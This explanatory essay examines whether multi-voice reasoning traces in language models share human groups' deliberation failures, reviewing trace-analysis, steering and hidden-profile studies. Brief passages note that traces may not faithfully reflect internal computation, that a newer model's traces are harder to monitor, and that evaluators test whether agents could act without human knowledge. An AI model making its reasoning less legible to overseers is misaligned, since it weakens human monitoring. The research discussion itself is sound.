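# Do multi-voice reasoning traces reproduce the failures of human group deliberation?

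## What is a multi-voice reasoning trace, and how could it fail as a group does?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far and adding it. Developers train the program on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model that has also been trained by attempting problems with checkable answers. This training strengthens whatever ways of writing led to correct answers. A reasoning model writes out its working before its final answer, and that working is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

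In an article on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, the machine-learning author Raschka gives the example of a model asked to find two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, rejects the pair and then finds 3 and 7, which meet both conditions. It generates this trace the same way it generates any other text, with each new token depending on the question and the tokens before it. The trace therefore serves as scratch paper and adds computation before the answer.

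Many traces are less tidy than this and read as though several people were arguing over the problem. When human groups argue, they sometimes ignore what only one member knows, settle too soon, or end up more biased than their members were at the start. A trace that reads like a discussion might have these faults, avoid them, or have different ones.

Take an invented example. A night train leaves at 23:00 on Saturday and arrives at 07:00 on Sunday, and the clocks go forward one hour during the night. How long is the journey? A trace might run:

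> It leaves at 23:00 and gets in at 07:00, so that's eight hours. But hold on, the clocks go forward that night, so one of those hours never happens. Right, so it's eight hours by the station clocks, minus the hour that drops out. The journey takes seven hours.

A voice is a stretch of a reasoning trace that reads as one speaker with its own view or role. A trace is multi-voice when two or more voices in it question, contradict or answer each other. In the passage, one voice proposes eight hours, another objects, and a third settles the matter. The passage has no speaker labels, and another reader could reasonably draw the boundaries between voices elsewhere.

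*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) looked for four conversational behaviours in traces: a question followed by its answer, a shift to another viewpoint or approach, a conflict of perspectives, and a reconciliation of conflicting views. By its definitions, "But hold on" opens a conflict, and the sentence that starts with "Right" reconciles the two sides.

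Calling part of a trace a "voice" does not imply that it is a separate mind. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating such a discussion. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tracked eight "personas", including an explorer, a verifier and an arbiter, in a model's internal activity while it wrote a single trace. They call the resulting signal a polylogue, but say the term does not imply discrete agents or voices inside the model.

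### Four arrangements that look alike

Writers on the subject use "debate" and "reflection" loosely, so readers can easily mistake a result about one arrangement for a result about another. For this question, the most important differences between arrangements are in what each participant can see.

| Arrangement | What runs | What is in view | Where the final answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
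| Multi-voice trace | One model, once | For every voice: the question and all earlier text of the trace | The model writes it after the trace |
| Self-critique | One model, at least twice | For the review: the question and the first answer, sometimes the first trace too | The model keeps or revises its first answer |
| Self-consistency | One model, many separate times | For each sample: the question only | A count picks the most frequent answer |
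| Multi-agent debate | Several model instances | For each instance: the question, its own instructions and the messages from the others | The instances agree or vote |

All the voices in a single trace share the same written facts. Once the clock change is written down, the model can use it in generating every later token. But members of a human group arrive with separate memories, and the hidden-profile experiments on lost information depend on that. A trace could still go wrong if the model fails to use a fact that is available to it.

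Self-critique begins only after the model has produced an answer, so a phrase such as "let me check that" in the middle of a trace is part of the trace. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Reasoning models*, an ordinary conversation keeps earlier answers but discards the reasoning behind them. A user who asks for a second look therefore gets a review without the first trace. Anthropic's equivalent guide for Claude models, *Thinking*, describes an encrypted copy of the trace that developers can send back, from which the company's server reconstructs the original for the next turn. The same request ("check your answer") can therefore be two different experiments, depending on whether the model has access to its first trace.

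Self-consistency generates samples independently and takes a vote on their final answers alone. Suppose that one trace in ten accounts for the clock change and the other nine do not. The vote comes out at eight hours, and the one trace's reasoning about the clock change has no effect on the other nine.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard form of multi-agent debate, in which several instances propose answers and criticise each other's reasoning over a number of rounds. The designer often assigns the roles, which a single trace doesn't need. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), for example, one instance in a mathematics task is told to be a rigorous formalist who justifies each step, and another to be a creative explorer who tries several approaches. The instances may be less different than their instructions suggest. Shin (2026) contends in *The Reasoning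 Trap* that copies of one model produce "diverse phrasings of the same perspective". The same concern applies to the voices in a trace, which also come from one model, although Shin's experiments used separate agents.

### The three failures as tests

**Lost considerations.** A minority consideration is a fact, argument or candidate answer that few voices put forward. It is lost if it appears in the trace but has no effect on the answer, even though it would change the answer if accepted. Suppose the train trace had contained the remark about the clocks and still ended on eight hours. To test whether the remark would change the answer, an investigator can state the clock change as a settled fact and see whether the model moves to seven hours. To test whether the remark had any effect in the trace, the investigator can have the model rewrite the rest of the trace many times, both with the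 remark and without it. If the distribution of final answers is the same in both cases, the remark had no effect.

The middle condition is needed because most objections deserve to fail. For example, a voice might point out that the train stands at a border for twenty minutes. This should change nothing, since the wait is part of the journey, so the trace loses nothing by dropping the point. The test as stated does not cover whether the change would be an improvement, but a study can check that separately on problems with a known answer.

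**Early convergence** means that the answer is fixed while relevant evidence or alternatives remain unexamined. To measure it, a researcher needs to find the commitment point, after which further text no longer affects the final answer, and list what the trace had not yet considered by then. The researcher can estimate the commitment point by cutting the trace after each paragraph, making the model answer at once, and finding the earliest cut from which the answer stays the same.

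A commitment point near the start is not by itself evidence of failure. In Raschka's example, 3 and 7 satisfy both conditions, and once the model has checked them, nothing is left to examine. Any further checking would be confirmatory reflection, meaning further reasoning that leaves the first candidate answer unchanged, and would only take more time. But if the train question names two cities in different time zones, a trace that settles on seven hours without considering the time difference has converged early, though it has not lost a consideration, because no voice raised the point.

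**Amplified bias.** A bias is amplified if the multi-voice answer is more biased than the average of single-voice or independent answers. Let *b* measure an error tendency over a set of questions, say the share of answers that fall for a particular trap. With *n* answers for comparison, the condition is

b(multi-voice) > (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

Using the average as the baseline matters because voting can amplify a bias without any discussion. If each of five independent answers has a 60% chance of falling for the trap, the average failure rate is 60%, but the majority falls for it about 68% of the time. A multi-voice trace that failed 65% of the time would be worse than the average but better than the vote. Group polarization is the shift of a group, after discussion, further in the direction its members already leaned. Research on it also uses the members' positions before discussion as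 the starting point.

Single-voice answers are harder to get, since a model that tends to write in several voices has to be made to write in one. Kim and colleagues show one way to do this by training small models on worked solutions to the same problems, all with correct answers, written as either dialogues or monologues. They compared how accuracy developed in the models and did not measure bias, but the design would work for both. Length also matters, because if the multi-voice traces are longer, a difference in bias could come from the additional text.

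### Direct evidence and evidence by analogy

The only direct evidence comes from studies that apply these tests to traces themselves, by reading a trace, cutting it, editing it, or altering the model's internal activity while it writes. Studies of human groups, people who argue several sides alone, self-critique, votes across samples, and groups of model agents provide evidence only by analogy. For example, *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) examines groups of models. Its findings are a reason to look for overstated consensus inside a trace, but they don't provide an estimate of how often it happens there.

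Like the voices in one trace, samples from one model share that model's errors, but the samples don't interact with each other. Members of a human group do, though each brings a separate memory. Whether a result about one case applies to another depends on which features the two share. For example, Shin's central theorem is that, over successive rounds of debate, the messages cannot on average gain information about the original evidence. The proof assumes that each round depends only on the one before. It is far from obvious that this assumption holds in a single trace, where the question and any evidence it contains remain in view to the end. Shin conjectures that the theorem extends to other closed systems of reasoning.

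Direct evidence also has a weakness because, as Raschka notes, a trace is not guaranteed to describe faithfully everything that happens inside the model. An objection that looks decisive in the trace may have had no effect on the result. Editing traces and rerunning the model therefore gives stronger evidence of what affects the result than only reading the traces.

Researchers need access to a model to edit its traces, and this largely determines which models they have studied. Most published trace studies use open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026, whose developers release the parameters so that anyone can run them and inspect every token. Kim and colleagues analysed DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and Herrmann and colleagues used four models considerably smaller than DeepSeek-R1. All of these models are weaker than the best models of December 2026.

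Outsiders mostly cannot see the raw traces of the strongest models. According to Anthropic's documentation, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers receive a summary written by a different model or, by default, an empty field, and the server ignores any text they put in that field. OpenAI also offers summaries instead of the raw text. Its guide dates from GPT-5.5, but Raschka, who sees no big change for users with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the company has hidden most of its traces since o1, its first reasoning model. Google returns only summaries for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 series, and its guide does not cover Gemini 4. Google used to show raw thoughts, and developers protested when it replaced them with summaries. VentureBeat reported that a Google product manager responded by calling the change "purely cosmetic".

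The difference between a full trace and a summary matters for the tests above. A summary might leave out an objection that made no difference to the answer, and a reader could not tell whether the trace lacked the objection or the summariser dropped it. Testing the effect of deleting a sentence from the trace also requires access to the trace itself.

Companies give some outsiders fuller access to reasoning traces by agreement. The blogger McCanna, citing Anthropic's mid-2026 documentation, reported that full thinking output required an enterprise contract. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought. METR used this access to assess whether AI agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission, not whether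 voices in a trace ignore one another. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, describes such access as voluntary for the companies.

It is therefore uncertain how well results from the open models carry over. Stronger models may handle objections better, but they may also write fewer of them down. According to Raschka, OpenAI reports in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model's traces are somewhat harder to monitor than its predecessor's, mostly because they are shorter and less informative.

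## Do reasoning traces really contain several voices?

There is good evidence that reasoning models write text that reads more like conversation than the text of comparable models without reasoning training. It is less clear that a trace contains a definite number of voices, or that the exchanges between them improve the answers apart from the checking and retrying that come with them. Most of the evidence comes from Kim and colleagues. They draw on the theory that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others, and propose that models reason well partly because they simulate such arguments.

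### Conversation in the traces

Kim and colleagues collected traces on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which were built from the same respective base models but trained mainly to follow instructions. They prompted the instruction-tuned models to write out their steps too. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted the four conversational behaviours in every trace.

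A long trace has more room for any behaviour than a short one, so the researchers adjusted for length with a regression:

Y = β × (model) + γ × log(length) + μ(problem) + error

Y is 1 if a trace shows the behaviour more than once and 0 otherwise. μ accounts for whatever is specific to a problem, such as its difficulty. β is the gap between a reasoning model and its counterpart on the same problem, for traces of the same length.

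| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against V3, adjusted | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B, adjusted | Average count per trace, R1 and V3, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 points | +45.9 points | 6.7 and 3.1 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 points | +37.8 points | 3.5 and 1.1 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 points (p = 0.13) | +29.3 points | 3.2 and 1.5 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 points | +34.4 points | 2.0 and 0.6 |

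The paper's main text lists the other three behaviours for DeepSeek-R1 but omits conflict. The figure for conflict is in the supplement and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. DeepSeek-R1's traces contain about twice as many conflicts as DeepSeek-V3's, but the difference nearly disappears when length is held equal. This weakens the abstract's claim of "broader conflict" in both reasoning models. The adjustment may be too strict, though. Each objection lengthens the trace, so holding length equal could remove part of a real difference.

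The judge also coded the traces with a scheme that Robert Bales devised in 1950 for small human groups. It has twelve roles in four families: asking, giving, positive reactions and negative reactions. The reasoning models asked more and showed more positive and negative reactions. But the negative family combines disagreement and antagonism with "tension", which includes expressing uncertainty, so a person who voiced doubts while working alone would score on it too. QwQ-32B's traces averaged 9.7 instances of tension, 3.1 of disagreement and almost none of antagonism. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, agreement was more common than disagreement (3.6 against 2.6).

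Conversation was more frequent on harder problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged six conflicts per trace on graduate-level science questions and 0.5 on Boolean expressions. That fits the idea that conversation helps solve hard problems, but a struggling writer would also produce more false starts to argue with.

Kim and colleagues attribute different shares of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage to social behaviours in different versions of their work. The share is over 60% in the abstract on Google's research site and more than 20% in the full paper, while the abstract in the listings of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives no figure. The supplement suggests where the gap comes from. The estimate splits the advantage into paths that run through the measured behaviours (together about 0.08) and a direct effect that those behaviours don't explain. The direct effect is 0.06 in the supplement's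 text but 0.253 in its table. The social share is about 57% with the smaller value and about 24% with the larger.

The same table does not support argument as the source of the benefit. Conflicts and perspective shifts are associated with slightly lower accuracy, other things equal. Multiplying the coefficients through shows that positive reactions, which are mostly agreement, account for nearly all of the net social benefit. It would make sense for a model to write "yes, that works" just after finding the right answer, so the success may well produce the agreement.

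### How a judge counts voices

Kim and colleagues gave the judge a different prompt to count voices. The judge had to say how many perspectives a trace contained, fill in a ten-item personality questionnaire on behalf of each, describe each one's expertise, and assign every stretch of text to one of them. It found five perspectives in a DeepSeek-R1 trace on a chemistry problem, including a planner, an expert who recalls similar reactions and a sceptical verifier. It found only one in DeepSeek-V3's trace on the same problem.

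A judge told to look for voices may find them even where there are none, so the researchers tested it on 1,196 transcripts of human debates from the Intelligence Squared series, each with two to eight participants. They removed the speaker labels and merged each transcript into a single block of text. The judge's speaker counts had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers (1 would be a perfect match in ordering). It assigned 82% of the text to the right speaker in debates with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. Its average accuracy was 73% when weighted by the number of voices it reported in model traces.

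The judge can therefore separate speakers when there are several. But every transcript had at least two, so the test doesn't measure how often the judge splits one person's writing into several voices. Including worked solutions by single human authors would have measured this. A rank correlation also wouldn't reveal a constant overcount, since a judge that always added one voice would still rank the transcripts in the right order.

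The wording of the prompt makes overcounting likely. It lists "but", "wait", "let me check" and a move from calculation to verification as possible signs of a new perspective, and tells the judge to treat each identifiable shift as a boundary. By that standard, a student who sets up a sum, works it out and checks it could count as three voices. The judge did not apply the standard mechanically, since it found only one voice in DeepSeek-V3's chemistry trace. The difference between the two types of model is probably real, but the absolute counts are much less reliable.

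The behaviour counts have a similar problem, because the judge can count a "conflict of perspectives" in a trace where it finds only one voice. When DeepSeek-V3 had to reword a sentence, it wrote one short paragraph comparing synonyms. The judge found a single voice there but also counted two perspective shifts, one conflict and one reconciliation.

### Making a model more conversational

Comparing models cannot show that conversation improves reasoning, since reasoning training changes many things at once. Kim and colleagues therefore intervened in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a much smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output). The experiment had four steps:

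1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. It gave them 32,768 features from one middle layer.
2. For each feature they sampled about 50 passages of ordinary text in which it was active, and a judge model estimated what share of them were conversational.
3. From the features that were mostly conversational and tended to become active near the start of a sentence, they picked number 30939. It responds to words such as "Oh!" that mark surprise or realisation, and 65.7% of its uses were in conversation.
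4. They had the model solve 1,024 problems from the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. At every token they changed the layer's activity from h to h + s·d, where d is the feature's direction and s is the strength of the push.

Without steering, the model solved 27.1% of the problems. With s at +10 it solved 54.8%, and with s at −10 it solved 23.8%. All four conversational behaviours became more frequent under positive steering and less frequent under negative steering, with trace length held equal.

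This is a strong result, but it has at least two possible explanations. The model may have done better because it argued with itself, or because the push made it check its work and try again, with the conversational tone as a side effect. Verification rose by 5.8 instances per trace and backtracking by 0.9. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with another path model, which attributed 0.066 of the effect to verification and similar habits and 0.228 to a direct route. But the direct route covers everything they did not measure, which need not be social.

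Length is one possible explanation for the difference in accuracy, because Kim and colleagues do not adjust the accuracy figures themselves for it. In the sample they print, the unsteered model writes one paragraph and reaches a wrong answer using numbers that weren't in the problem. The steered model writes for pages, with a "wait" every few lines, before it finds that (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) makes 75. It had written that 46 and 54 make 100, and that 77 minus 52 is 25, long before it combined the two results.

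The researchers' control experiment better shows what conversational features do in general. They steered with 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, on 16 problems each. Accuracy was 4.2 percentage points higher with the conversational features than with the others. This is evidence for a benefit specific to conversational features, though it is far smaller than the gain of nearly 28 points from feature 30939.

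Kim and colleagues also report that steering activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, which they take as a sign of more diverse perspectives inside the model. The labels on those features are questionable. Feature 26139 appears in their list of personality features as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" and in their list of expertise features, with identical activation figures, as "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties". The model was doing arithmetic, so the second label seems more plausible.

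### Dialogue against monologue in training

Kim and colleagues also tested whether conversation appears when training doesn't reward it. They took Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion), and trained it on Countdown by reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that reasoning models go through. Nine tenths of the reward was for a correct answer and one tenth for correct formatting. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions with answers and conflicts of perspective became more common. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined.

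An annotated trace from step 120 shows how little such a conflict can involve. The judge found two personas, a calculator and an evaluator who comments that nothing is working. In its opening turn, the calculator mainly tries four sums and notes after each that it misses the target. The judge recorded four questions with answers, four perspective shifts, four conflicts and four verifications in that turn. It apparently counted the same few lines under all four headings, which would help explain why conversation and verification rise together.

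The two personas also didn't bring much variety. The trace contains eight numbered attempts, introduced by phrases such as "let's try another approach", but only four are different. Two sums each appear three times, with only the order changed, and neither persona points out the repetition.

Reconciliation hardly increased during training. Kim and colleagues interpret this to mean that the approaches compete and do not form an effective ensemble. This finding is the closest of theirs to the failures of human groups, but it may be harmless here because a Countdown attempt either reaches the target or doesn't, so two failed attempts leave nothing to reconcile. The researchers set out to measure the benefits of dialogue and did not test for lost considerations, early convergence or amplified bias. For example, they did not delete an objection from a trace to see whether the answer changed.

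To compare dialogue with monologue, they fine-tuned copies of the small model on matching sets of worked solutions in each form before reinforcement learning. The dialogues had two, three or four characters. At step 40, the dialogue model reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue model 28%. With a different base model, Llama-3.2-3B, the dialogue model scored 11% to the monologue model's 5% at step 70, and 40% to 18% at step 150. One figure caption says that both kinds of model "eventually converge", but the main text says that the dialogue models end up higher. The Llama scores show no sign of convergence by step 150.

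Using the same problems and answers rules out the simplest objection, that one model learned more facts, but the solutions still differ in content. In one printed dialogue, a character wrongly throws out the pair 2 and 7, and the other says "wait a second" and restores it. The monologue on that problem never makes the mistake. So the dialogue model may have learned to spot and repair an error, which a single voice could also have demonstrated. A fairer comparison would use monologues in which one writer makes and corrects the same errors. Other dialogues contain no disagreement. In one, three characters take turns narrating who swapped which ball with whom.

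Dialogue training on Countdown also sped up later learning on a very different task, telling true political claims from false ones. For this task, the researchers compared the dialogue model only with a model that had seen no worked solutions, so training on monologues might have helped as much.

It is also uncertain whether any of this holds for large models. *DialogueReason* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which imposed structures such as self-debate helped mainly smaller models and could hold back larger ones.

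### One model under two descriptions

Shu and colleagues worked with QwQ-32B, the model in which Kim and colleagues found the clearest signs of conversation. They call its traces monologues, and they interpret "wait" as a symptom of wandering attention, whereas Kim and colleagues interpret it as a new voice. They used reinforcement learning to train QwQ-32B to reason as an explicit dialogue, with a scene and a cast of characters, and compared the result with the original model on mathematics and science questions. To make the task harder, they combined up to ten questions into one prompt.

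On single questions, the dialogue model did slightly worse than the original, scoring 86.9% overall against 88.1%. With three or more questions joined, it did better, and with ten it scored 78.6% against 75.1%. The gap was widest on problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, where the dialogue model scored 37.7% with ten questions joined and the original scored 26.7%.

On joined questions, the original model sometimes answered only the first and sometimes jumped between them without finishing any, which helps to explain the pattern. Shu and colleagues illustrate the dialogue style with a second model, which they trained from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. It opened a new scene for each question, moving for instance from a "Quantum Café" to a "Theoretical Physics Hall" with different characters. The dialogue version of QwQ-32B wrote more like a monologue within each character's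 turns. If it also gave each question its own scene, its advantage seems to come from keeping separate tasks apart. A benefit from disagreement should have shown up on single questions too. The dialogue version also had extra training that the original lacked, so even its gain on joined questions is hard to attribute to dialogue alone.

The two teams disagree mostly about definitions. A "wait" that contradicts the previous line is enough for two voices if a voice is any stretch of text with its own role, but QwQ-32B's ordinary traces have only one voice if a voice needs a name and a character. Kim and colleagues take no position on the deeper question of whether the voices are agents of any kind, and their results don't depend on the answer.

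No one appears to have repeated their voice counts independently. The closest follow-up, by Herrmann and colleagues, looked for roles in the model's internal activity. For each of eight personas, they gave a model one prompt that encouraged the role and another that suppressed it. The difference in average activity gave them a direction for that persona, which they could track through a trace. Eight fully distinct roles would give eight independent directions, but they found the equivalent of 1.9 to 3.7, depending on the model. The directions for the solver and the verifier were especially close.

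The directions also matched the text only weakly. A judge model labelled each paragraph with a persona, and in two of the four models, internal activity predicted those labels worse than guessing the most common personas did. Random directions predicted whether an answer would be correct about as well as the persona directions did. When Herrmann and colleagues steered along the persona directions at chosen paragraphs, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points in three models and fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth.

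This evidence counts against the voices in a trace corresponding to well-separated parts of the model. But it doesn't directly test the voices that Kim and colleagues counted, because Herrmann and colleagues took their eight roles from a theory of human problem solving. Roles defined from the traces themselves, such as a proposer and an objector, might be more clearly separated.

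## How do human groups lose information and settle too early?

Human groups lose information when some facts never come up in discussion, and when members give little weight to facts that do come up because they already favour another option. Groups also tend to choose the option their largest faction favoured at the start. Psychologists have good experimental evidence for most of this, but much weaker evidence for groupthink, the best-known account of premature agreement.

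### The hidden-profile experiment

In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone holds favour a wrong option, and the right one emerges only when members pool what they hold privately. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student-body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, which other students had rated in advance as good, neutral or bad. In one version of the task, the attributes reached the group like this:

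| Candidate | Full profile | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 2 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad |
| B | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 5 neutral, 1 bad |
| C | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 1 good, 8 neutral, 1 bad |

The experimenters gave each member a different pair of A's eight good points, but showed everyone all four of A's bad points. They showed everyone all of B's good points, but split its bad points among the members. B therefore looked best to each member, although the four together had enough information to see that A was better. The experimenters also told everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

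When every member had read the full profiles, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose A. When the information was split as in the table, 5 of 21 groups did (24%). In a third version, which led half of each group towards B and the other half towards C, only 2 of 17 groups chose A (12%). Before discussion, 23% of the students with partial information preferred A. 18% of their groups chose A, so talking brought them no closer to the best candidate. These students remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, even though most had read those points at the start.

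"Best" here means only that the balance of attributes favoured A. Some fully informed groups did not choose A, so the fair benchmark is 83%, not 100%. A hidden profile is also designed to be a worst case. When private and shared facts favour the same option, a group can follow its first impressions and still be right. The experiment therefore shows what groups do when their first impressions mislead them, but not how often that happens in ordinary life. Most participants in this line of research have been undergraduates, according to *Quality of group decisions by board members*.

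The basic result is robust. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, list seven replications by other teams and their own, and they found it again. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found in a meta-analysis of 65 studies that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to choose the best option than groups whose members all had the full information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. If that figure is an odds ratio, as is usual when researchers pool yes-or-no outcomes, the difference in success rates is smaller than it sounds. For example, a success rate of 83% with full information would correspond to about 38% with a hidden profile.

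The meta-analysis also correlated decision quality with two measures of discussion, as Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. The correlation was 0.56 for coverage, the extent to which a group brought out its members' private facts, and 0.25 for focus, the extent to which the group concentrated its discussion on those facts. Mentioning a fact at all seems to matter more than dwelling on it. But these correlations don't establish that mentioning private facts causes better decisions, since a group that already leans towards the right option has more reason to mention the facts that favour it.

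### Why private facts count for less

The simplest cause is that shared facts are more likely to come up. Any member can mention a shared fact, but a private one comes up only if the one person who knows it remembers it and chooses to say it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues filmed their groups and found that members brought up 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the private ones, and repeated the shared ones more often. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, saw the same imbalance in groups of three deciding which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of these groups' decisions depended only on how much private information they discussed.

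A second cause would operate even if the group discussed every fact. In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) asked groups of three to judge students from short descriptions, first individually and then together. A fact influenced the group's judgement more when more members had known it beforehand. Averaging alone would produce this effect. Suppose a fact raises the rating of anyone who knows it by six points, and the group settles on the mean of its members' first ratings. The fact then raises the group's rating by six points if all three members knew it and by two if only one did. A group could discuss the fact at length and still get this result if the discussion didn't change those first ratings.

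A third cause is that members often negotiate from their first preferences and never properly examine the facts. In one group that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues filmed, the three members said whom they preferred, found that they agreed, and stopped without mentioning any facts. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) tested whether the order of discussion matters. As Nicholson and colleagues report, 40% of face-to-face groups solved a hidden profile when they had to exchange facts before preferences, but only 7% did when they exchanged preferences first.

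Bargaining cannot be the whole explanation, though. In another of these experiments, participants received invented preferences from group members who did not exist. Of these participants, 28% found the right answer, compared with 61% of those who received no preferences. There was nobody to bargain with, so knowing the preferences must have changed how people dealt with the facts.

Members' beliefs about the task also affect whether a group finds the answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) gave groups a murder mystery with the critical clues split among the members. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, 67% did, compared with 35% of those that believed the evidence was insufficient and that they could only make a judgement. The groups that believed they had enough evidence also spent more of their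 discussion on the critical clues.

### Facts that people hear and discount

The fourth cause is that people who have formed a preference judge later facts by whether they fit it. They therefore tend to keep the preference even when they have all the facts and are working alone. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave participants partial information about job applicants and then a written discussion that contained all the facts. Most of those whose first information was misleading still failed to find the best applicant. They rated facts that supported their first choice as better than facts against it, and this difference statistically accounted for their tendency to keep that choice.

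People can do this without meaning to. One explanation is that they accept facts that fit their beliefs with little thought but closely examine facts that contradict them. They find more weaknesses when they look more closely, so the contradictory facts seem worse on average.

The 2003 experiments had not quite removed other people's influence, because the written discussion showed colleagues confirming the shared facts, which mostly supported the wrong applicant. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, separated the effect of this confirmation from that of participants' own first preference. They led some participants to prefer candidate B, whom the confirmed facts also favoured, and others to prefer candidate C, whom those facts did not favour. In each group, 58% kept their first choice after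 reading all the facts, which favoured candidate A. So people did not need their colleagues' confirmation to stay with a wrong preference.

A second experiment by the same team removed the discussion altogether. Participants worked from plain lists of facts about three applicants for a professorship. The results for individuals and for groups of three were:

| Who decided, and how | Chose the best applicant |
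|---|---|
| One person: read one list, stated a preference, then received the other two lists | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| One person: received all three lists together | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| One person: received a single list of all the facts | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| A group: one list each, then a discussion | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| A group: all the facts for everyone, then a discussion | 5 of 5 (100%) |

Participants in the first two rows all ended up with the same three lists and had as much time as they wanted. The main difference was that some stated a preference after the first list, and their success rate was 25%, compared with 78% for the others. No one withheld facts from the participants or pressed them to agree.

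The samples are small, and Faulmüller and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. They labelled the first list "Your information" for the people who stated a preference, but attributed all three lists to colleagues for those who did not. Since people tend to value their own information more, the label may explain part of the gap.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the failure to repetition, because people don't correct for encountering the same argument several times. But repetition seems to have done little harm to the participants in the table's second row, who also read every shared fact three times and did nearly as well as those who read each fact once. It might do more harm in a spoken discussion.

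Faulmüller and colleagues then asked how much of the failure of groups this one cause could explain. Suppose that a quarter of members reach the right answer after hearing everything, as in the first row. If a group of three decides by majority, it needs at least two such members:

P(right by majority) = 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16

If one correct member is always enough to persuade the others, the chance is higher:

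P(right if truth wins) = 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

The real groups succeeded 7% of the time, which is far below 58% but not significantly different from 16% in so small a sample. If groups decide by majority, discounting facts could therefore account for nearly all of their failure. Even in the ideal case, 42% of groups would fail with all the facts shared, so making members share more information would help only up to a point.

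The bias is stronger when people believe that most of their group agrees with them. In *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) had students choose between two applicants and then read further facts that favoured the one they had not chosen. Before reading these facts, some students were falsely told that most of their group agreed with them. Only 22% of these students switched to the better applicant, compared with 53% of those who heard nothing about the others and 56% of those who believed that everyone else disagreed with them.

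The students also rated the relevance, credibility and direction of every fact, and Rothmund and colleagues compared these ratings with those of people who had no preference. Averaged over all the students, the ratings of new facts showed no significant bias, but students who thought they were in the majority were more biased than those who thought they were alone. False agreement therefore harmed the students more than false disagreement helped them. This is surprising, because the three colleagues who supposedly disagreed all preferred the right applicant, and students could have succeeded just by copying them.

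Telling the students that the task had a provably right answer made no difference to their decisions (41% chose correctly, against 47% of those told it was a matter of judgement). Stasser and Stewart had found that a similar belief helped groups a great deal. Rothmund and colleagues suggest that it helps mainly because groups then discuss more of the relevant facts. But their manipulation was weak, so it may have failed to convince the students.

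The bias can also appear before people make a firm decision. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) found that uncommitted people evaluating a single option interpreted new information to support their first leaning.

### The pull of the first majority

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, the distribution of members' first preferences predicted the group's choice very well. In 25 of the 56 groups, three members initially preferred one candidate and the fourth preferred another. The majority's candidate won in 24 of these groups, and the remaining group chose someone nobody had initially preferred. In 16 groups, two members preferred the same candidate and the other two disagreed with each other; the pair's candidate won in 13 of them. All seven groups that chose A even though the information was split among members had at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

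Real juries show a similar pattern. For *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 criminal trials to reconstruct their first ballots. When the first ballot split unevenly, the majority won in almost nine cases out of ten. Most of the exceptions were hung juries, and the minority hardly ever persuaded the majority.

This does not show that juries stop thinking after the first ballot. All jurors hear the same trial, so a first-ballot majority often reflects the evidence, and an ideal jury would usually side with it too. Jurors may also misremember the ballot. The hidden-profile results are better evidence of early convergence because the experimenters arranged for the first majority to be wrong.

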